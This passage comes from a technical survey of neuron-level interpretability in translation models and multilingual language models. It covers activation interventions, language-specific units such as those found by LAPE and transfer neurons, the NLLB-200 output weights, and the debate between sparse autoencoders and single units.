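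The tense unit has the same problem. If a researcher sets it to 0.4 at "supported", the units that identify the word still have their values for "supported", and the encoder may never produce that combination. But any test that changes only one property will create unusual combinations, so an unusual combination isn't always a reason to reject the result.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless changes from misleading ones. A change is harmless if its abnormal part *v* doesn't affect the next layer's output. If that layer multiplies the activations by a matrix *W*, this happens when *Wv* = 0, because then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. A change is misleading if it activates a part of the network that normal inputs never activate. For example, a decoder unit might switch on only when the tense unit exceeds 1.5, and might happen to favour present-tense verbs. Setting the tense unit to 3 would then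 produce the expected present tense, but through a decoder unit that ordinary sentences never activate. Grant and colleagues found abnormal activations with three common methods, including one based on the difference between class averages, but they stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

Researchers disagree about how often such hidden routes matter. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises the dispute and describes a way to measure how well researchers can detect these routes. The method gives real models extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the researchers know which interventions are misleading and can score detection methods accordingly. The paper also cites a finding that a patch's effect depends increasingly on interactions with other units as the patched activations move further from the originals, which is another reason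 to prefer small changes.

A practical check is to measure how unusual the changed activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (which score the answers of language models), uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

Here *a* is the changed vector, μ is the average of the normal ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. For one unit, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. For several units, it also accounts for their correlations. If two units with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 have a correlation of 0.9, then (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0 but (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5. The second distance is larger because units that normally rise and fall together rarely have opposite signs, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

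The library flags distances above 2 by default. This threshold is sensible for one unit but far too strict for a layer of 500, where even normal activations typically have a distance of about √500, or 22. A threshold based on the distances of unmodified activations is better. The library labels a flagged change harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference under study, and harmless otherwise. This label doesn't distinguish a real mechanism from a misleading one, because a successful intervention is also supposed to have a large effect.

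Testing a range of settings is more informative than reporting only the best one. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, describes a language model unit that responds to several things but has a consistent effect over a limited range, where adding between 0.25 and 2 to its activation steadily favoured "Austin" over "the". For a translation unit, a researcher could plot the probability of the present-tense verb against the unit's value and mark the range of values that occurs in ordinary text. If the probability changes only outside that range, the unit probably has little to do with tense in normal translation.

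Minimal pairs could reduce the abnormal combinations. In the earlier pair about putting a report on the table, the researcher would copy the tense unit's value at "put" from the "every day" sentence into the "yesterday" one. That value occurs naturally at "put", and the rest of the vector should differ less between these sentences than it does between two different verbs. The decoder still has access to "yesterday", so the Spanish verb might stay in the past even if the unit affects tense. For comparison, the researcher could replace all 500 units at "put" to measure how large an effect is possible, and replace randomly chosen units one at a time to estimate the effect expected by chance.

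## Transformer translators and language models that translate

Most of the translation results so far come from LSTMs, but nearly all current translators are transformers. Some are dedicated translation models with an encoder and a decoder, and others are general language models that translate when prompted. Researchers record activations in much the same way for transformers as for LSTMs, but the units behave so differently that some plots that work well for an LSTM show almost nothing for a transformer.

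The feed-forward units are the best candidates for plotting, and there are many of them. The 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a multilingual translator from Meta, has 4,096 in each layer, twice as many as the original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The language model Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 across its 32 layers. Many of these units are at or near zero on most tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some units never activate on a large, varied collection of text.

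Blank heat maps are therefore normal. If a unit is active on one token in 1,000, a 25-token sentence has a 97.5% chance of not activating it. The researcher has to search a corpus for tokens that activate the unit before plotting anything, which makes it harder to avoid the biases of top examples. The Gaussian model that Bau and colleagues used for detection also fits these units badly, because their activations have a spike at zero and a long tail. A cut-off slightly above zero is a better starting point.

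Many recent language models compute each activation as a product of two numbers:

$$u = a(W_g x) \odot (W_1 x)$$

Here *a* is a smooth function similar to the cut-off at zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore describe a unit's positive and negative activations separately. One unit in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B is strongly positive on the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

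A multilingual translator also uses one vocabulary of word pieces for all its languages. The piece "de" is a word in Spanish, French and Dutch, so the activation table needs a language column. In NLLB-200, a token at the start of the translation marks the target language. Its row is worth keeping for the same reason as the end-of-sentence row.

### Position as an input

An LSTM has to learn to track position. A transformer receives it as an input, because attention alone takes no account of word order. A common method adds a fixed pattern of waves to the word embeddings. *Transformer-based Single-Cell Language Model* (2024), a survey of transformers in cell biology, gives the formulas:

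$$PE_{pos,\,2i} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{pos,\,2i+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

The token's position is *pos*, the number of elements in the running vector is *d*, and *i* numbers the pairs of elements. With 512 elements, counted from 0, the pattern in element 0 repeats about every six tokens, while the pattern in element 154 rises from 0 to 1 over the first 25 tokens. The word embedding adds its own value to each element, but averaged over many sentences, element 154 would look like a position unit before any training. Finding a position unit in the running vector near the input is therefore much less informative than finding one in an LSTM.

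Feed-forward units that track position are more interesting, because the model has to learn them. *Neurons in Large Language Models* finds units that are active only within a certain range of positions, whatever the text. In the second layer of a language model with 125 million parameters, ten such units together cover every position the model can process.

The regression that Shi and colleagues used for length could easily miss these units. Suppose ten units each cover a tenth of the positions. A unit for a middle range has an R² with position near zero, and a unit for the first or last tenth reaches only 0.27, although all ten together reach 0.99. Explained variance would identify each unit immediately.

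The ranges may also be too long to show up in a single sentence. If a language model processes 2,000 tokens at a time, ten ranges average 200 tokens each, so one of these units could stay on throughout a translated sentence. A translator that processes one sentence at a time would need much shorter ranges, and it isn't clear whether these translators have similar units. The paper also finds that larger language models are less focused on absolute position.

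### The output words that units favour

Ruiz Wilson's master's thesis, *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model* (2024), examined the 4,096 feed-forward units in the last layer of the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200. The abstract mentions activations, but all the results come from the weights, which show the words each unit makes more or less likely.

This works because the last layer is so close to the output. Let *g* be the activations of its units and *x* the running vector before the layer's update. The matrix W_out turns the activations into an update, and W_U turns the running vector into a score for every vocabulary item:

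$$(g\,W_{out} + x)\,W_U = g\,(W_{out} W_U) + x\,W_U$$

Row *i* of the product W_out W_U shows how much unit *i* adds to each item's score when its activation is 1. The calculation leaves out the bias terms and the normalisation before the output. Normalisation multiplies each element of the running vector by its own learned factor, so the true effects could differ somewhat from these weights.

To find out whether a unit favours a language, Ruiz Wilson took the items with the highest weights and estimated how likely each was to belong to each of 108 languages, using about 243 million tokens of text. He repeated this for the items with the lowest weights. He then ranked the units by entropy, which is low when the items belong to a few languages and high when they are spread evenly over many.

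At first, almost every unit looked English, because English made up 31% of the tokens and Spanish 0.7%, and Bayes' rule weights each language by its share. Suppose English and Spanish were the only two languages, and a word piece accounted for one in 1,000 Spanish tokens and one in 10,000 English tokens. The piece is ten times more typical of Spanish, but about 82% of its occurrences would be in English because the text contains so much more English. Ruiz Wilson corrected this by giving every language the same prior probability, which would make the piece count as 91% Spanish.

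He also tried tf-idf, a measure from search engines. It multiplies a piece's frequency in a language by the logarithm of 108 divided by the number of languages that contain the piece. A piece that occurs in every language gets a weight of zero, and one that occurs in only three gets a large weight.

The unit with the lowest entropy favours Bantu languages, a large African family. Tf-idf separates the family fairly well from the rest, although French scores slightly higher than Lingala, a Bantu language. Lingala has borrowed many words from French, which may be why.

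Unit 2949 has low entropy among its most negative weights, so it makes certain words less likely. Equal priors linked these words to English and Bosnian, while tf-idf linked them to Serbian and Bosnian, with Macedonian third. Ruiz Wilson notes that Serbian and Bosnian are so similar that many people consider them varieties of one language. Spelling could also explain the result, since all three languages appear here in Cyrillic, and Serbian and Macedonian use letters such as љ, њ and џ that Russian and Bulgarian don't have. A unit that suppresses pieces with these letters would produce the same chart.

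Unit 2088 combines the two written forms of Norwegian with Slovenian, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian in Latin script. It might have two unrelated functions, or the two groups might share some short word pieces. Either way, a list of the pieces would be more useful than the chart of languages, but the thesis prints such a list for only one unit.

That unit, number 2865, shows why. Its entropy is 4.52, which Ruiz Wilson describes as very uniform. (The maximum for 108 languages is 4.68 with natural logarithms and 6.75 with the base-2 logarithms in his formula, so he presumably used natural ones.) A researcher looking only for language units would have discarded it as noise. But its most negative weights are all on punctuation, including question marks, commas, full stops and brackets, except for one on the letter "e". The unit therefore makes punctuation less likely whenever its activation is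 positive.

The weights don't show when the unit is active. It might be active in the middle of phrases, where a comma would be wrong, or it might never be active. Recording its activations would distinguish these cases.

The thesis's abstract calls the units in this layer "highly interpretable", but its four detailed examples come from the extremes of a ranking of 4,096 units. Related languages share words, so their output vectors may point in similar directions, and the vectors furthest along even a random direction could then mostly come from one language family. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this kind of pattern in BERT. A good control would mix the units' weights at random and count how many mixtures favour a few related languages.

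The language marker also allows a simple activation test. A researcher could translate one English sentence into Swahili, which is a Bantu language, and then into French, changing only the marker. If the Bantu unit is active only for Swahili, the researcher could then switch it off and see whether the Swahili translation changes. Ruiz Wilson suggests boosting the units for languages with little training data to improve their translations, but he didn't test this.

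### Finding units for one language

For general language models, researchers usually look for language-specific units in the activations. The standard method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), comes from Tang and colleagues (2024). It measures the share of tokens on which a unit is active in each language, *p*, and divides these rates by their sum:

$$q_\ell = \frac{p_\ell}{\sum_{k} p_{k}}, \qquad H = -\sum_\ell q_\ell \ln q_\ell$$

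Suppose a unit is active on 30% of Japanese tokens and 1% of tokens in each of 20 other languages. Japanese then has a share *q* of 0.6, and the entropy *H* is 1.87, well below the maximum of 3.04. A unit active on 3% of Japanese tokens and 0.1% of tokens in each other language has the same entropy but is rarely active. The method therefore also removes units whose activation rate is not high in any language.

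In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied LAPE to four language models and 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the language-specific units are in layers 17 to 28. The 1% of units with the lowest entropy include 1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but only 61 for English. English probably has so few because units active on English are active on most other languages too, which makes their entropy high. The low count isn't evidence that English matters least to the model, since about 95% of its training data is English.

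Related languages share many units. Swedish and Danish share 290, about two thirds of the 420 and 431 listed for them in the appendix, although the overlap is given as about three quarters in the main text. Languages with their own scripts share few units with languages in Latin script. Gurgurov and colleagues think complex writing systems may need dedicated units, but some of these units could be responding to the characters rather than the language. Running the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters would help distinguish units that respond to Hindi from units that respond to Devanagari.

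### Changing the output language

Gurgurov and colleagues then tried to make the model answer in a chosen language. They translated six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", into all 21 languages. For each question, they raised the activations of the target language's units and, in some runs, switched off the units of the question's language. They used an automatic language identifier to check which language the model answered in. The table shows the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with the largest set of units, taken from the 5% with the lowest entropy.

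| Change to the target language's units | Target units only | Question's units also switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Add their average activation in that language | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Set them to that average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from their average in the other languages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

The units clearly affect the output language, but even the best method failed almost half the time. It worked better for languages such as Chinese, Japanese and German than for languages that are probably rarer in the training data. The measure is generous because it checks only the language of the answer, not whether the answer makes sense. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine fluency closely.

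Switching units off also showed which languages the model uses as substitutes. Without its English units, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. Without its English and French units, it mostly used Russian. Even then, it gave some answers in English, so English output doesn't depend only on the selected units.

The gains were smaller for translation itself. Gurgurov and colleagues raised the activations of units for different languages while the language model Mistral-Nemo translated sentences from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set. They report modest improvements or no effect for most language pairs, and raising the target language's units usually helped. Hindi and Urdu improved with almost any language's units. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that some of the units have several functions. Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with the chosen language.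 Mondal and colleagues had earlier found that changing or fine-tuning language-specific units did little for transfer between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having added activations instead of replacing them.

### Units that move text between languages

Several studies suggest that language models convert non-English text into a form close to English in their early layers, then convert it back near the output. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for the units responsible for these conversions in three models, including LLaMA3-8B.

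They first averaged the running vectors for many sentences to find the centre of each language's region and the centre of a shared region close to English. They then scored each unit by how much its contribution moves the running vector towards one of these centres:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{average of } \left[\cos(h + u_i v_i,\; C) - \cos(h,\; C)\right]$$

Here *h* is the running vector just before the feed-forward update, *C* is the centre, *u* is the unit's activation and *v* is the pattern it adds. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If *h* is (1, 0), *C* is (0, 1) and the unit adds (0, 0.5), the cosine rises from 0 to 0.45, so the unit's score for that sentence is 0.45.

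In layers 1 to 20, they looked for units that move text towards the shared centre, and in the later layers for units that move it back towards a particular language. The later units distinguish languages more clearly. Many are probably the kind that LAPE finds, which would explain why language-specific units are common near the output.

Tezuka and Inoue tested the early units by setting the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, about 0.2% of the model's units, to zero and asking the model factual questions. They graded the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table covers only questions whose answers originally scored above 0.5.

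| Language | Original F1 | Change without the transfer units | Change without 1,000 random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The transfer units are plainly important, but it is odd that Dutch and Italian lost the most without them. Both languages are already close to English in the model's early layers, and Tezuka and Inoue use this to explain why the Dutch and Italian representations still matched English fairly well without the units. By the same reasoning, these two languages should depend on the units least.

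Many of these units may do general work that isn't specific to transfer between languages. About 860 of the 1,000 units selected for Dutch are also among the 1,000 selected for Italian. Asking the questions in English with these units set to zero would test whether their role is general, since English text should need little transfer. The random units are also a weak baseline, because the score favours units that make large contributions, while a random unit is often near zero already, so setting it to zero changes little. Random units with equally large contributions would make a fairer comparison.

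### Translation models with the same units

Gurgurov and colleagues, and Tezuka and Inoue, studied general language models. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, examined what happens to the units when such a model becomes a specialised translator. They trained eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs.

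For each layer of each model, they listed how often each unit was active and compared the lists by cosine similarity. In the middle and upper layers, the similarity between the specialised models was typically above 0.98. They concluded that training didn't create separate sets of units for different languages.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the cosine of 0.98 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Activation rates are never negative, so even unrelated lists can have a high cosine. If the rates average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, two unrelated lists have a cosine of 0.97. Subtracting each list's average first would give a stricter comparison. The models also began as copies of the same network, so unit 500 in one had the same weights as unit 500 in another before training. The separately trained LSTMs of Bau and colleagues did not share a starting point in this way.

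Gain and colleagues also counted language-specific units with a method similar to LAPE. For translation from Hindi into English, the count on the English output rose from 1,680 to 3,472 during training. The counts for Bengali, Tamil and Telugu ended between 3,444 and 3,553. The output is English in all four cases, so these units can't be specific to the language being written. They might respond to traces of the source language or to differences in subject matter. The same unit can also be counted for several languages, and the nearly equal totals suggest that many of the same units were counted in all four.

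Models with similar activation rates can also compute very different things. Gain and colleagues tried to merge the models by combining their weights. When all four translated into English, the best merged model kept much of the specialised model's ability, scoring 33.5 BLEU on Hindi against 37.8. When they translated from English, the best merged score was only 9.9 for Hindi, against 29.2, and at most 0.5 for Telugu, against 15.6.

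Gain and colleagues trace this mainly to the last layer. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Last-layer similarity averaged 0.78 to 0.89 for models translating into English, depending on the source language, but 0.10 to 0.25 for output in the four Indian languages. Two models can therefore use the same units about equally often even if the combined effect of those units is very different, and a count of active tokens would not reveal this.

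### Units or learned directions

Many researchers think single units are the wrong thing to plot because a model represents more properties than it has units. The invented example below has two units and three properties, each with its own direction 120 degrees from the other two.

| Property present | Unit A | Unit B | Month feature | Currency feature | Negation feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
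| Month | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Currency | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Negation | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Month and currency | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Unit A doesn't distinguish currencies from negation, and unit B is equally high for a currency whether or not a month is also present. The three features on the right separate these cases better. Each feature measures how far the two units' values extend in its own direction and sets negative results to zero. A heat map of the month feature would mark only the months, though at half strength when a currency is also present.

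The sparse autoencoders described earlier learn such directions from recorded activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes their two aims, which are to reconstruct the original activations accurately and to use as few features as possible at a time. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) writes the two steps as

$$z = \phi\left(W_{enc}(h - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f z_f\, w_f + b_{dec}$$

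The first step turns the running vector *h* into feature values *z*, most of which the function φ keeps at zero. The second step rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's direction *w* by the feature's value and adding the results.

Features look promising for controlling output language. Gurgurov and colleagues cite Chou and colleagues (2025), who switched the language of the output with high accuracy by changing a single feature, at least for languages with plenty of training data. They also cite Deng and colleagues (2025), who found that removing language features harmed performance in the corresponding language. These results can't be fairly compared with the 55.4% success rate for units, because the models and tasks differ.

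Arora and colleagues argue that the case against units depends partly on a poor comparison. Earlier studies compared features with the elements of a feed-forward layer's output, after the layer's second matrix had mixed the units together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, where the cut-off function acts on each unit separately.

Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the score is the gap between the two words' scores. They estimated the effect of each unit on this gap, kept the units with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their averages. *Faithfulness* is the share of the original gap that survives:

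$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{kept units}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every unit fixed at its average, and 3.8 with all but 200 units fixed, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also fixed only the selected units to check that the gap disappears.

About 200 units, counting the same unit at two words as two, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Matching this took roughly as many sparse autoencoder features, or about 100 times as many of the layer's output elements. The method of estimating each unit's effect also mattered, because units still did somewhat worse than features with an older method.

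A small set of units can control agreement without each having a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues describe one important unit in layer 17 as positive on plural nouns across languages, but its automatic description mentions a plural suffix only for negative activations. Another unit in the agreement results has the description "the term 'Times' in various contexts". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that 200 units are too many for a person to interpret easily and that the descriptions need improvement.

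Some single units did have a consistent effect. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing one unit in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. Arora and colleagues multiplied the unit's activation by values between 0 and 2, a much smaller change than the extreme settings in the LSTM work.

The two approaches may also overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Transcoders*, which are related to sparse autoencoders, learn to imitate a whole feed-forward layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of their features correspond to single units. One of its examples is a prompt to translate the Russian word "красное" (red). One feature involved in the answer closely matches a single unit, while two others match unit 5039 only weakly and are active only on "red".

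When training included an extra objective that favours features matching small combinations of units, 67% of the features had a similarity above 0.6 to their combination. This shows that features can stay close to the units, but not that they do so without the extra objective.

The evidence on both sides comes from general language models, and little or no published work seems to apply sparse autoencoders to dedicated translators such as NLLB-200. A researcher plotting learned features in one of these models would probably have to train an autoencoder first and check how much of the original activation it fails to reconstruct. The model's own feed-forward units need no extra training and have no reconstruction error, so they are a sensible place to start.
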